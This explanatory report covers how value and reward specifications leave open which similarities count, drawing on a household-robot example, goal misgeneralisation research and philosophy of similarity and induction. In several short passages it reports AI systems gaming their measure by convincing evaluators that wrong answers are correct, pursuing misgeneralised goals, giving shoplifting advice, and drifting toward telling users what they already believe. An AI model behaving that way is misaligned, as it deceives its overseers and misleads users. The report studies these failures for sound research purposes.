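# Which similarities count: what reward and value specifications leave open for AI systems

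## What does a specification of values or rewards leave open?

In artificial intelligence, a specification is whatever tells a system what people want from it. It may be a formula, a set of labelled examples, a set of comparisons in which people picked the better of two answers, an instruction, or a written principle. People produce it with a finite number of cases in mind, and the system then meets other cases. To apply a judgment about an old case to a new one, the system has to treat the two as alike in some respect, such as colour, price or sentimental value. A specification can be right about every case it covers and still leave open which respects count. Any two things are alike in some respects and unlike in others, which is why the philosopher Nelson Goodman held that calling two things similar tells us little until someone names the respect.

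A system's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. Designers often shape a policy with a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each outcome or step, and then use training or planning to try to make the total large. Reward functions and policies both depend on *features*, the measurable properties of a situation that a reward function or a trained model can use, such as an object's weight or whether it has writing on it. Programmers used to choose features by hand, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that modern neural networks learn them during training. In an image model, for example, the early layers may detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

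*Training* means adjusting a network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, until its outputs on the training examples are good by some measure. A *language model* is a network trained on an enormous body of text, at first only to predict the next word. Developers then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of data. They may also apply *reinforcement learning*, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, often based on human ratings. The measure used in training is usually a proxy for what the developers want. Bengio and colleagues give next-word prediction as an example. The developers want a product that gives accurate and helpful answers, and that aim only partly coincides with predicting the next word.

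A system's *generalisation* is how it applies what it learned to cases outside its training. Generalisation is hardest to predict under *distribution shift*, when the situations in use differ from those in training.

### Six items and two more

Suppose a household robot has to learn what to keep when it tidies a room. Its owner shows it what to do with six items. She keeps her passport, a wedding photo with the couple's names on the back, and a signed contract. She throws away a food wrapper, a flyer, and a broken pen. Everything she keeps carries a person's name, was in a drawer, and is something she would miss. None of the rubbish has any of these properties. The next day the robot finds a child's unsigned drawing on the floor and an addressed junk letter in a drawer.

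| Item | Owner's verdict | Carries a name? | Lay in a drawer? | Would be missed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | keep | yes | yes | yes |
| Wedding photo | keep | yes | yes | yes |
| Signed contract | keep | yes | yes | yes |
| Food wrapper | throw away | no | no | no |
| Flyer | throw away | no | no | no |
| Broken pen | throw away | no | no | no |
| Child's drawing | none yet | no | no | yes |
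| Junk letter | none yet | yes | yes | no |

Each of the last three columns gives a candidate rule, under which the robot keeps an item if the answer is yes. If the robot gets one point for every item it handles as the owner did, all three rules score six out of six. On the two new items, the rules no longer all agree. A robot that goes by what would be missed keeps the drawing and throws away the letter, as the owner would wish. A robot that goes by names or by drawers does the reverse and scores zero out of two, while random guessing would score one on average.

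If two rules agree on all the training examples but give different verdicts on a new case, that case is a *distinguishing case* for them. The drawing and the letter are distinguishing cases for "would be missed" and either of its rivals. They don't distinguish the name rule from the drawer rule, which agree on both. The robot would need something like a library card on the kitchen floor to tell those two rules apart.

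Three yes-or-no properties make $2^3 = 8$ possible combinations, and a rule must specify whether to keep an object with each one. The six items cover only two combinations, all yes and all no. The owner's choices don't settle the other six, so $2^6 = 64$ different rules based on these three properties alone fit everything the owner did, more than the table shows. One such rule is "Keep it if at least two answers are yes." Real objects also have weights, colours, ages and prices, so even more rules would fit.

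People who read the table see immediately that only the last column matters, because they know the purpose of keeping things. The six verdicts don't contain that knowledge.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the situation in general terms in *Goal Misgeneralization*. A learner chooses a function $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights, according to its score on training data $D_{\text{train}}$. The learner can go wrong when two settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, both score well on $D_{\text{train}}$ but behave differently on the later data $D_{\text{test}}$. Which one training produces depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes it prefer one rule to another when both fit the data, and on accidents such as the random numbers that training starts from.

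### Three ways to lose the drawing

Suppose the robot throws the child's drawing away. One possible cause is a *wrong verdict* on a case the specification covers. The owner may have been in a hurry the day before and tossed out a drawing with the flyers, or the manufacturer may give the robot a point for every object it removes from the floor. The remedy is to correct the verdict or the reward. Researchers call this problem misspecification, and they call it specification gaming when a system does well by the flawed measure in ways the designers did not foresee. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment of this kind in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate.

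Her verdicts may instead all have been right but fit several incompatible rules. This is *underdetermination*, or *underspecification* from the designer's point of view. The six verdicts were ambiguous before anyone switched the robot on, and they would have been just as ambiguous if the robot had settled on the right rule.

Finally, the robot may have learned an *unintended rule* from those correct verdicts and then followed it competently. This is usually called goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system is still capable of the intended task in the new setting and its behaviour fits some other goal, which rules out a robot that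 just freezes when it sees crayon.

Underdetermination makes unintended rules possible, and inductive bias and chance determine whether one appears. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not predict which goal training will produce. From here on, this report focuses mainly on underdetermination and the unintended rules it allows. It also covers wrong verdicts where the same problem causes them.

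The official vocabulary has only two terms for these three things. Bengio and colleagues separate *goal misspecification*, where the goal a developer or user gives is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, from *goal misgeneralisation*, where a model draws incorrect general lessons from its training data. Their glossary adds that the misgeneralised goal is one "consistent with its training data". This implies underdetermination, because a goal can be consistent with the data and still wrong only if the data are consistent with more than one goal.

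### Where the boundaries blur

Researchers disagree about whether underspecification belongs with misgeneralisation or misspecification. Shah and colleagues say misgeneralisation arises because the feedback was underspecified rather than incorrect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes underspecification as a frequent cause of misspecification.

Both can be right, depending on what counts as the specification. If it is the owner's six verdicts, it contains nothing about the drawing, and the error arises in the learning. Suppose instead that an engineer uses the same six items to write a formula that adds one point for every named object kept and subtracts one for every named object lost. The formula assigns a value to every object in the house, but the drawing's value is zero, so this time the specification itself is wrong. Yet the engineer and the robot made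 the same inference from the six items. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the two failures as distinct but acknowledges that a proxy objective that works in training and fails outside it produces much the same behaviour as misgeneralisation.

A reward function that is correct in every situation does not remove the problem either. In the coin experiment, the agent received its reward if and only if it collected the coin, which correctly stated the goal. But training uses only the rewards the function gives in the situations that come up, and in those situations the coin was always in its usual place.

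Shah and colleagues also adopt a scheme with three objectives: the *ideal* objective that the designers have in mind, the *design* objective that they use to build the system, and the *revealed* objective that best describes its behaviour. A gap between ideal and design is specification gaming, or "outer" misalignment, and a gap between design and revealed is goal misgeneralisation, or "inner" misalignment. This scheme misses underdetermination. On the six training items, the owner's wishes, her verdicts and the robot's behaviour match perfectly, so there is no gap to measure until the drawing turns up.

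When a real system misbehaves, it can be impossible to tell whether it learned an unintended rule from correct feedback or the feedback itself was wrong. InstructGPT was an early language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning contained few harmful questions. On harmless questions, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it does harm" lead to the same answers, so the model could have learned the first rule from correct feedback. But the people who rated the answers had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training. They might well have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the feedback was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings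 on such questions were noisy, with some raters favoring the harmful answers and others not. Shah and colleagues leave the case open, which seems correct.

The forum essay *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* considers a hypothetical chatbot that learns from human approval, in a simplified design that its author warns is not how current language models work. "Say what is true" and "say what the user believes is true" earn the same approval when the user is well informed, so those ratings leave the choice between them open. When the user is mistaken, the ratings favour the second rule, which is the wrong one. The essay argues that a good predictor of approval will therefore drift towards telling people what they already think. It reports no experiment, but its example shows how a few mistaken ratings can favour one rule even when many correct ratings fit both.

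The distinctions are still worth keeping because the remedies differ. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates specification from generalisation for this reason, while acknowledging that the failures interact and amplify each other. An owner who rechecks her six verdicts will catch a wrong one, but she won't learn which rule the robot took from them.

### Smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* is an early statement of the problem for AI. It criticises Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train simple machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to build the result into more powerful machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky had earlier objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces. Hibbard had replied that this assumed an absurdly poor implementation, since a superintelligent machine would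 recognise expressions better than any human and would not mistake a molecular picture for a real expression.

*Magical Categories* answers that reply. Yudkowsky grants that telling a smiley-face from a smile is easy in the sense that the two images differ, but deciding whether a new image *counts* as a smile is a different kind of task. He imagines training data with three smiles marked positive, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked negative. Later the machine, now far more capable, encounters another smile, some galaxies, some nanofactories and two molecular smiley-faces. A classification that counts the molecular faces as smiles and one that excludes them would both fit every label in the training data. Which one the machine adopts is, in his words, "a property of how the AI performs induction", but the correct one depends on what the people who gave the labels want.

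He supports this with a calculation. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways of dividing them into positive and negative. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining divisions, so narrowing them to one using labels alone would require labelling all $2^{65536}$ possible images.

The essay also retells a story about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. The network correctly sorted its 100 training photos and 100 more that the researchers had held back, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The photos of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days. Yudkowsky warns that the story may not be true, so it isn't evidence. It does illustrate why photos held back from the same batch could not reveal that the network had learned to tell cloudy days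 from sunny ones.

The count is correct, but it shows only that the labels do not exclude the molecular faces. A machine trained on human smiles might still reject them, because no learner gives equal weight to every division of the images. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he says that learning from labels is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias. Hibbard's position is probably stronger now than in 2008, because language models trained on a vast amount of human writing can explain why a molecular smiley-face is not a happy person.

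Even if the machine has the right concept, Hibbard also needs training to have tied its goal to that concept and not to a similar one. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book Alice's meetings with friends, nearly always in restaurants. When the pandemic comes, the assistant knows that she prefers video calls but keeps booking restaurants, because its training never distinguished the goal of booking restaurants from the goal of booking wherever Alice prefers. Experiments are needed to find out how often real systems behave this way, and neither party had any in 2008.

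Yudkowsky also argues that labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether it would be murder to switch off Terri Schiavo's life support. Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose case had divided the public a few years earlier. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations her case raises did not affect the labels. The people who supplied the labels had not yet worked out a rule for such a case themselves, so the difficulty goes deeper than the machine choosing the wrong rule.

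## Why is it not enough to say "treat similar cases alike"?

Even if the robot's owner added to her six verdicts a general instruction to treat each new item as she treated the old ones most like it, the robot would still have to choose which resemblance to act on. People often give each other instructions like this, and they usually work. But the child's drawing resembles the passport, because she would miss either one, and it also resembles the food wrapper, because neither has a name on it or came out of a drawer.

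Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) is the classic attack on the idea that similarity can settle such questions by itself. In each stricture, Goodman argues that similarity can't serve a purpose philosophers had given it. The strictures on pictures and metaphors matter little here, but the others bear on what anyone can learn from examples.

### "Do that again"

A small printed "a" looks more like a small "d" than like a capital "A", yet people count "a" and "A" as the same letter. Overall resemblance doesn't explain this, so the letters would have to be alike in some particular respect. When Goodman asks which respect, the best answer he can offer is that all a's are alike in being a's, which is true but circular.

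Actions raise the same difficulty. Someone who has just swatted a fly and is told "Do that again" may reasonably ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the same arm movement. Scientists need at least a partial theory before they can tell whether they have repeated an experiment. Two performances are of the same symphony if they comply with the same score, however different they sound. Goodman says that how people group ordinary actions depends on their purposes and interests. An owner who tells her robot to tidy up the way she did yesterday is giving the same kind of instruction without stating her purpose.

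Prediction looks like a safer job for similarity, since people often say that science assumes the future will be like the past. Goodman assures his readers that it will be, whatever happens. He plots some measurements that lie on a straight line and points out that they also lie on many curves. Put numbers to it: three measurements at $x = 1, 2, 3$ give $y = 1, 2, 3$. The line $y = x$ passes through all three points, and so does every curve of the form

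$$y = x + c(x-1)(x-2)(x-3),$$

because the added term is zero at each of them. At $x = 4$ the added term is $6c$, so the curve predicts $4 + 6c$, which can be any number at all if one picks $c$ to suit. Whatever the fourth measurement turns out to be, it will be like the earlier ones in lying on some curve with them. Goodman suspects that people's habits of prediction explain which similarities they count, and not the other way round. (His invented colour word "grue" makes the same trouble for predictions in words.)

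He also describes three discs. One is half red and half blue, another is half blue and half yellow, and the last is half yellow and half red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. So a robot that learned only which pairs of objects belong together could not conclude that all the objects share a single property, even if every answer it received was correct.

Goodman's last stricture is the most general. If sharing one property makes two things similar, everything is similar to everything, but if they must share all their properties, nothing is similar to anything else. Goodman argues that we can't measure similarity by counting shared properties either, because any two things have exactly as many properties in common as any other two.

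### The ugly duckling theorem

According to Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling", as stated in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022), any two different things have as many predicates in common as any other two. By this count, an ugly duckling resembles its siblings as much as they resemble one another.

Four kinds of object are enough to see why. Two questions from the tidying example tell them apart, namely whether the thing carries a name and whether its owner would miss it. The passport carries a name and the owner would miss it, while neither is true of the food wrapper. The junk letter carries a name but the owner wouldn't miss it, and the drawing has no name but the owner would miss it. A predicate is any description that is true of some of these kinds and false of the rest, and descriptions that are true of exactly the same kinds count as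 one predicate. A predicate can be true or false of each of the four kinds, so there are $2^4 = 16$ predicates, including one that is true of everything and one that is true of nothing.

A predicate that is true of both the drawing and the passport can be either true or false of the letter, and either true or false of the wrapper, so there are $2^2 = 4$ such predicates. The count is the same for any other pair of kinds.

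| Paired with the drawing | The four predicates true of both |
|---|---|
| Passport | would be missed; would be missed or has a name; would be missed or has no name; true of everything |
| Junk letter | has a name or would be missed, but not both; has a name or would be missed; lacks at least one of the two; true of everything |
| Food wrapper | has no name; has no name or would be missed; lacks at least one of the two; true of everything |

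With $n$ kinds there are $2^n$ predicates, and any two kinds share $2^{n-2}$ of them. Counting differences as well doesn't help, because each of the two also has $2^{n-2}$ predicates that the other lacks. Goodman's own version counts classes of individual things and leaves out the empty class, so four things have 15 properties between them instead of 16, and any two still share 4.

Whether a property seems artificial depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. To people, "would be missed or has no name" surely seems like a phrase put together by a logician rather than a real property. But suppose we call an object "matched" if the questions "would it be missed?" and "does it have a name?" get the same answer. The passport and the wrapper are then matched, and the other two objects are not. A speaker whose basic words are "missed" and "matched" can describe all four objects as fully as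 anyone else. For that speaker, "has a name" is the artificial phrase, since it means "both missed and matched, or neither".

This changes which things are similar, even if only basic properties count. In the ordinary vocabulary, the drawing shares one basic property with the wrapper and none with the junk letter. In the other vocabulary, the reverse is true. Quine (1969) made the general point that defining similarity by shared properties still leaves us to settle what counts as a property.

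Nobody believes that all things resemble each other equally, so some assumption behind the count must be wrong, most obviously the assumption that every predicate counts the same. If "would be missed" gets all the weight, the drawing belongs with the passport, but if "has no name" gets it, the drawing belongs with the wrapper and goes in the bin. The count is compatible with either weighting, so the weights have to come from somewhere else.

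Goodman considered this solution but distrusted it, because importance changes with context and interest. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the colour and shape of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. Each would sort the bags differently. Similarly, suppose there are three glasses, the first two filled with colourless liquid and the third with bright red liquid. The first two look more alike, but if the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with a drop of vegetable dye, a thirsty person would group the first with the third.

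Stating the respect in which two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but Goodman thinks it also makes the word "similar" unnecessary. The pilot learns nothing more from "these two bags are similar in weighing 20 kilos" than from "these two bags weigh 20 kilos". Likewise, once the owner has said "treat things alike if I would miss them", she has replaced the appeal to similarity with an ordinary rule.

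### Tversky's formula

Psychologists had a reason not to give up so quickly, since people do rate how similar things are, and their ratings agree fairly well. Amos Tversky proposed the most influential account of how they do it in 1977. It represents each thing by a set of features. If $A$ is the set for thing $a$ and $B$ the set for thing $b$, then

$$s(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A \setminus B) - \beta f(B \setminus A).$$

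$A \cap B$ contains the features that $a$ and $b$ share, $A \setminus B$ those that only $a$ has, and $B \setminus A$ those that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how salient a set of features is, meaning how much it stands out. The nonnegative numbers $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the shared features count for similarity and how much the unshared ones count against it.

Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can differ, the formula allows A to be more similar to B than B is to A, which a simple distance does not. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) reports Tversky's finding that people rate North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Gentner explains a parallel finding about Nepal and China by the fact that most people know more about China, so it has more features of its own. In Tversky's model, those features reduce similarity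 less when China is the standard of comparison than when it is the thing compared.

A designer who applies the formula to the drawing still has a lot to decide. One option is to use the three features from the tidying example (has a name, lay in a drawer, would be missed), give each a salience of 1, let $f$ add them up, and set $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1. The drawing has one feature, the passport three and the wrapper none. The drawing's similarity is then $1 - 0 - 2 = -1$ to the passport and $0 - 1 - 0 = -1$ to the wrapper, so it is equally similar to both.

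Doubling $\theta$ breaks the tie: the passport scores $0$ and the wrapper $-1$, so the robot keeps the drawing. If $\beta$ is doubled instead, the wrapper scores $-1$ and the passport $-3$, so the robot throws the drawing away. A designer could also leave every number at 1 and list absences as features, such as "has no name". The wrapper then scores $0$ and the passport $-3$. All these settings sort the six old items correctly, so the owner's verdicts give no reason to prefer one setting over another.

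Tversky's formula starts from a list of features. In a passage that Medin and colleagues quote, he treats that list as the result of an earlier process, in which people extract what is relevant to the task from everything they know. His own data illustrate this process. He asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% picked Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% picked Sweden and 60% picked Hungary, though nothing about Austria, Sweden or Hungary had changed. People tended to divide the countries by political system when Poland was on the list, which at the time put Austria with Sweden, and by geography when Norway was on it.

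### What people do when they compare

Medin and colleagues asked whether this flexibility is unsystematic. They accept that a claim of similarity must specify the respects in which things are similar, and that the respects people use shift. But they argue that the act of comparing two things largely determines those respects, and does so systematically.

In one experiment, 24 students looked at pairs of simple drawings and listed what the two had in common and how they differed. Most sets included an ambiguous drawing, such as a figure with three prongs or four, depending on whether a bump at its right-hand end counted as a prong. Some students saw this figure beside one with three clear prongs, and others saw it beside one with four. They usually interpreted the ambiguous drawing to fit its neighbour. An average of 15.75 descriptions per set fitted the neighbour, and 4.86 fitted the figure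 that was absent. This held even for the lists of differences, where students who saw the four-pronged neighbour might write that the other figure had one warped prong. So the students decided how many prongs the figure had while comparing the drawings, not beforehand.

Another experiment varied the direction of the question. Thirty-six students listed common properties for 17 pairs of words, half of them answering "How similar is X to Y?" and half answering "How similar is Y to X?" They were more likely to mention that both animals live on farms when comparing dogs to cows than when comparing cows to dogs. Across all the pairs, two judges agreed that 368 properties better suited the second term in the question, the standard of comparison, and 312 better suited the first. The researchers concede that this difference is small, given that they had told students to think about the standard first.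 More strikingly, they observed informally that nobody mentioned being sold in cinemas when listing properties of candy bars, but it was the most common answer when people compared candy bars with popcorn.

The last experiment is closest to the robot's position, because it tested whether adding a third item changes which pair is ranked as more similar. Sixty-three students rated pairs of words from 1 (not similar at all) to 9 (highly similar), seeing some pairs alone and others as part of a set of three. Black and white scored 2.2 alone and 4.0 when red was included. Sunrise was rated more like sunbeam (5.2) than sunset (4.6) when the pairs appeared separately, but more like sunset (6.4) than sunbeam (5.7) when all three words appeared together. The ranking fully reversed in only two of the eight sets built around opposites and two of the thirty built around metaphors, but the average shifts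 were statistically reliable. The researchers admit that they had not expected the exact pattern for metaphors.

Medin and colleagues use this evidence to reply to Goodman. They argue that similarity changes with context, but if it changes lawfully, listeners can work out what a speaker means by "X is similar to Y" without being told in what respect. The researchers add that Goodman treats "similar" as a blank to be filled by a single property, which ignores how people combine many properties into one judgment. Someone who has never heard of quaggas, when told that they are similar to zebras, might feel fairly sure that they have hooves and less sure that they have stripes. The researchers offer this as an intuition, without data, but it is a good example of how people can guess at unlisted properties from the word "similar" even when nobody has named a respect.

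The reply answers the charge that similarity is empty. It is less useful for showing that similarity explains how people sort things into categories, a question Medin and colleagues leave open. They concede that if people's goals, theories and beliefs determine the respects in which things are compared, then the goals, theories and beliefs explain the sorting. In related work, they also found that the weight of a matching feature depends on which other features match, so assigning each feature a fixed weight would not reproduce people's judgments.

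### Can the respects be added up?

Even if everyone agreed on the list of respects, we might have no good way to combine them into a judgement of overall similarity. Much philosophy relies on such judgements. The philosopher Michael Morreau gave two examples in a 2008 talk, *Comparative Similarity*. On one theory of personal identity, whichever future person most resembles you overall is you. And on a common view of "what if" statements, whether a match would have lit if struck depends on what happens in the possible worlds where someone strikes it but which are otherwise most like ours. In *It simply does not add up*, Morreau (2010) calls overall similarity a poor foundation. He accepts that things can be more or less alike in a given respect, but argues that there is no good way to combine all the respects into one verdict.

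One simple method is to compare items two at a time and prefer the one that is closer in more respects, but this can fail to identify a most similar item. For example, the robot might find a birthday card and compare it with the photo, the contract and the flyer. In size, the card is closest to the photo, then the contract, then the flyer. In age the order is contract, flyer, photo, and in colour it is flyer, photo, contract. The photo beats the contract on size and colour, the contract beats the flyer on size and age, and the flyer beats the photo on age and colour. Each item loses to another, so none of them is the most similar.

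Adding up measured differences avoids the circularity, but someone then has to decide how many centimetres should count as much as one year. If a programmer adds the raw numbers, switching from centimetres to millimetres makes size count ten times as much. An overall score therefore contains decisions about trade-offs, which a designer may have made without noticing. This doesn't prove that every method fails.

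A weaker thesis than Morreau's is easier to accept: without some context, there is no determinate fact about which things are more similar overall. *Overall similarity, natural properties, and paraphrases* (2014) calls this "anti-resemblism". It still allows for an answer within a context, and Tversky and the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors each offer an exact theory of what such an answer could look like. In Gärdenfors's theory, similarity is closeness in a space, such as a space of colours, and the context determines which spaces matter and how far each one stretches.

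In *Two Accounts of Similarity Compared*, Decock and Douven argue that Tversky's theory is not preferable to Gärdenfors's just because it could be said to reduce similarity to identity, which is unproblematic. In Tversky's theory, two things share a feature when they have the same one, while Gärdenfors takes similarity as basic. The argument amounts to a defence of similarity as a respectable notion even if it reduces to nothing else.

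Either theory can also accommodate Goodman's complaint about context if we replace the single scale $s$ with a family of scales $s_C$, one for each context $C$. This seems a good answer to the charge that similarity is too slippery for science. But the robot needs the particular scale that applies in its owner's living room, and knowing that such a scale exists isn't enough to identify it.

### Who supplies the weights

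Similarity can explain and guide a good deal once it is settled which respects count and how much. A specification that tells a system to treat similar cases alike has to state those respects and their weights, or rely on a learner that already weighs things roughly as the people giving the instruction do. A human house-sitter usually does. Critics of similarity, as Medin and colleagues present them, suggest that laboratory ratings look stable partly because experimenters and participants find the same features natural, a "hidden contract" between them. An AI system shares that understanding only if its training has given it a similar sense of what matters, and whether training does so has to be measured.

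Even sharing people's sense of similarity might not be enough. Medin and colleagues describe a study by the psychologist Lance Rips, who asked people to imagine a round object three inches across. People judged the object more similar to a quarter than to a pizza, but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because pizzas vary in size and quarters don't. A robot that classified the object by those similarity ratings would have put it with the quarters.

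Seeing several examples together can sometimes reveal a respect in which they are alike that comparing them one by one would miss. In another experiment that Medin and colleagues report, people judged Dobermans to be more like raccoons than like sharks. Yet a different group thought a Doberman more likely to belong with a boar, a lion and a shark than with a boar, a lion and a raccoon. This is probably because the boar, the lion and the shark are all ferocious, which people notice when they see the three together. It helps that people already have the idea of ferocity and that the three animals have little else in common. The three things the owner kept have too much in common to single out one respect in this way.

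## Can more examples settle which rule was meant?

The owner could eliminate some rules by giving the robot more than six verdicts. Suppose she throws away the addressed junk letter and keeps a library card she finds on the kitchen floor. Sorting by name or by drawer no longer fits her verdicts, but "keep it if I would miss it" still does. So does "keep it if it carries a name and I would miss it", and a robot that follows that rule would throw away the child's drawing.

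She can rule out this rival too by keeping the drawing in front of the robot. But Goodman's best-known example, from his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), involves rivals that no amount of past evidence can rule out.

### Green and grue

Choose a future time $t$, such as the start of 2050, and let $E(x)$ mean that someone examines the object $x$ before $t$. In the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives, an object is *grue* if it meets this condition:

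$$\text{Grue}(x) \iff (E(x) \text{ and } \text{Green}(x)) \text{ or } (\text{not } E(x) \text{ and } \text{Blue}(x)).$$

An emerald examined in 2026 and found to be green will still be both green and grue in 2060, so the example doesn't require any stone to change colour.

A gemologist's notebook might list thousands of emeralds, all examined before $t$ and all green. She could write "and grue" beside each entry, because any green thing examined before $t$ is grue by definition. The notebook therefore contains as many positive instances of "all emeralds are grue" as of "all emeralds are green", and no exceptions to either. Yet the two generalisations conflict about the first emerald anyone digs up after $t$, because that emerald is grue only if it is blue.

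Waiting for $t$ to pass only tests versions of grue whose date has passed. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, set the date at 1 January 2020, using a version in which grue stones turn from green to blue at midnight. Emeralds stayed green that night, which refuted his version but no version with a later date. In terms of the tidying example, "examined before $t$" is a feature that has the same value in every example anyone can collect before $t$, so for any version not yet tested, the distinguishing case lies in the future.

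David Hume asked in the eighteenth century why past regularities should continue. Goodman's "new riddle" remains even if we grant that they do, because we still have to decide which regularities to extend. One piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does. One man in a room who is a third son doesn't support the claim that all the men in the room are third sons, although the two inferences have the same logical form. Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if its past instances support predictions about new ones. "Green" is projectible and "grue" isn't, and the riddle is to explain why.

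### Is grue just artificial?

Most people at first think "grue" is a trick word because its definition includes a date. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap suggested something close to this in 1947. He proposed that purely qualitative properties are projectible and that purely positional ones, which pick out particular times or places, are not.

Goodman replies with a companion word, *bleen*, which applies to an object if someone examines it before $t$ and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is green.

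| Stone | In English | In the grue language |
|---|---|---|
| Green, examined before $t$ | green | grue |
| Green, not examined before $t$ | green | bleen |
| Blue, examined before $t$ | blue | bleen |
| Blue, not examined before $t$ | blue | grue |

People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before $t$, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" is the word that refers to a date. Dorst explains that Goodman also doubted we can tell which predicates are qualitative without first asking the original question of which ones work well in predictions.

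A better reply is based on how people check whether a word applies. Someone with good eyesight and no calendar can tell that a stone is green, but can't tell whether it is grue. This asymmetry doesn't depend on which words a language treats as basic, and the philosopher Richard Swinburne built a solution on it. Still, it is not obvious why predictions should favour properties we can check without a clock, since scientists make good predictions using speed and age, which both require one.

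The claim that no theory of induction could prefer green to grue requires perfect symmetry between two pairs of words, green/blue and grue/bleen. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues against Goodman that this requirement defeats the claim. In ordinary cases, the surrounding facts break the symmetry. For example, traces of chromium make emeralds green, and chemists know of no way for chromium to respond to the date on which someone first looks at a stone. Restoring the symmetry would require rewriting chemistry and optics in the grue language as well. But then the two languages may simply describe the same world in different words, unless they differ over facts that nobody can express.

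This seems a good answer for emeralds, about which people know a great deal besides their colour. The robot has only the owner's verdicts.

### Counting the rules that remain

Suppose the robot has no such background knowledge. Its three yes-or-no questions distinguish eight kinds of object, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. The owner's verdicts have now settled four kinds, which leaves $2^4 = 16$ rules.

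| Example | Name? | In a drawer? | Missed? | Owner's verdict | "Missed" | "Named and missed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | yes | yes | yes | keep | keep | keep |
| Library card on the floor | yes | no | yes | keep | keep | keep |
| Junk letter | yes | yes | no | throw away | throw away | throw away |
| Flyer | no | no | no | throw away | throw away | throw away |
| Child's drawing | no | no | yes | none yet | keep | throw away |
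| Spare key in a drawer | no | yes | yes | none yet | keep | throw away |
| Dead battery in a drawer | no | yes | no | none yet | throw away | throw away |
| Old envelope on the floor | yes | no | no | none yet | throw away | throw away |

Each verdict on a new kind halves the number of rules that fit, so four verdicts leave $2^8 / 2^4 = 16$. The drawing is kept under eight of the 16 and thrown away under the other eight. The split is even because reversing the verdict on the drawing alone turns any rule that fits into another rule that fits. The same holds for every other unseen kind, and it would hold for the last one even if the owner had settled the other seven.

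With $n$ yes-or-no questions and $k$ settled kinds, $2^{2^n - k}$ rules remain. Twenty questions allow 1,048,576 kinds of object. An owner who gave a million verdicts, each on a different kind, would leave 48,576 kinds unsettled, and on each of these the remaining rules would still be split evenly between the two verdicts. Even settling every kind isn't final, because the robot can ask another question, such as whether it is 2050 yet, which doubles the number of kinds.

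The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert published in 1996, shows that every learning method does equally well on cases outside its training data if we average over all possible rules and give each the same weight. In the tidying example, every method gets half of the unseen kinds right on average, even one that always predicts the opposite of what a good method predicts.

The usual reply is that this even weighting is unrealistic. Giving all 256 rules the same weight amounts to assuming that the owner tossed a coin for each kind of object, in which case a learner could infer nothing about the drawing from her decision on the library card. Real owners have reasons, and people who keep one thing for a reason tend to keep others for the same reason.

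The reply is right, but it leaves open which uneven weighting the robot should use. Suppose the robot gives a sixth of its total weight to each of three simple rules: going by the name, by the drawer, or by what she would miss. It spreads the remaining half evenly over all 256 rules, which adds $1/512$ to each. The rules that still fit after the four verdicts have a total weight of $1/6 + 16/512 = 19/96$. Of these, the rules that keep the drawing have a weight of $1/6 + 8/512 = 35/192$, so the robot should put the probability that she wants it kept at $35/38$, or about 92%. If the third simple rule had been "named and missed" instead of "missed", the same four verdicts would have given about 8%. Neural networks also favour some rules over others, although nobody writes the weights down beforehand.

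### Habits, instincts and the structure of the world

Goodman's own solution relies on how people have used words in the past. They have generalised with "green", or with words that apply to the same things, far more often than with "grue", so "green" is better *entrenched*. If two conflicting hypotheses have equally good records, the one with better entrenched predicates overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if it has some support, no counterexamples and some cases not yet examined, and if all its rivals are overridden in this way.

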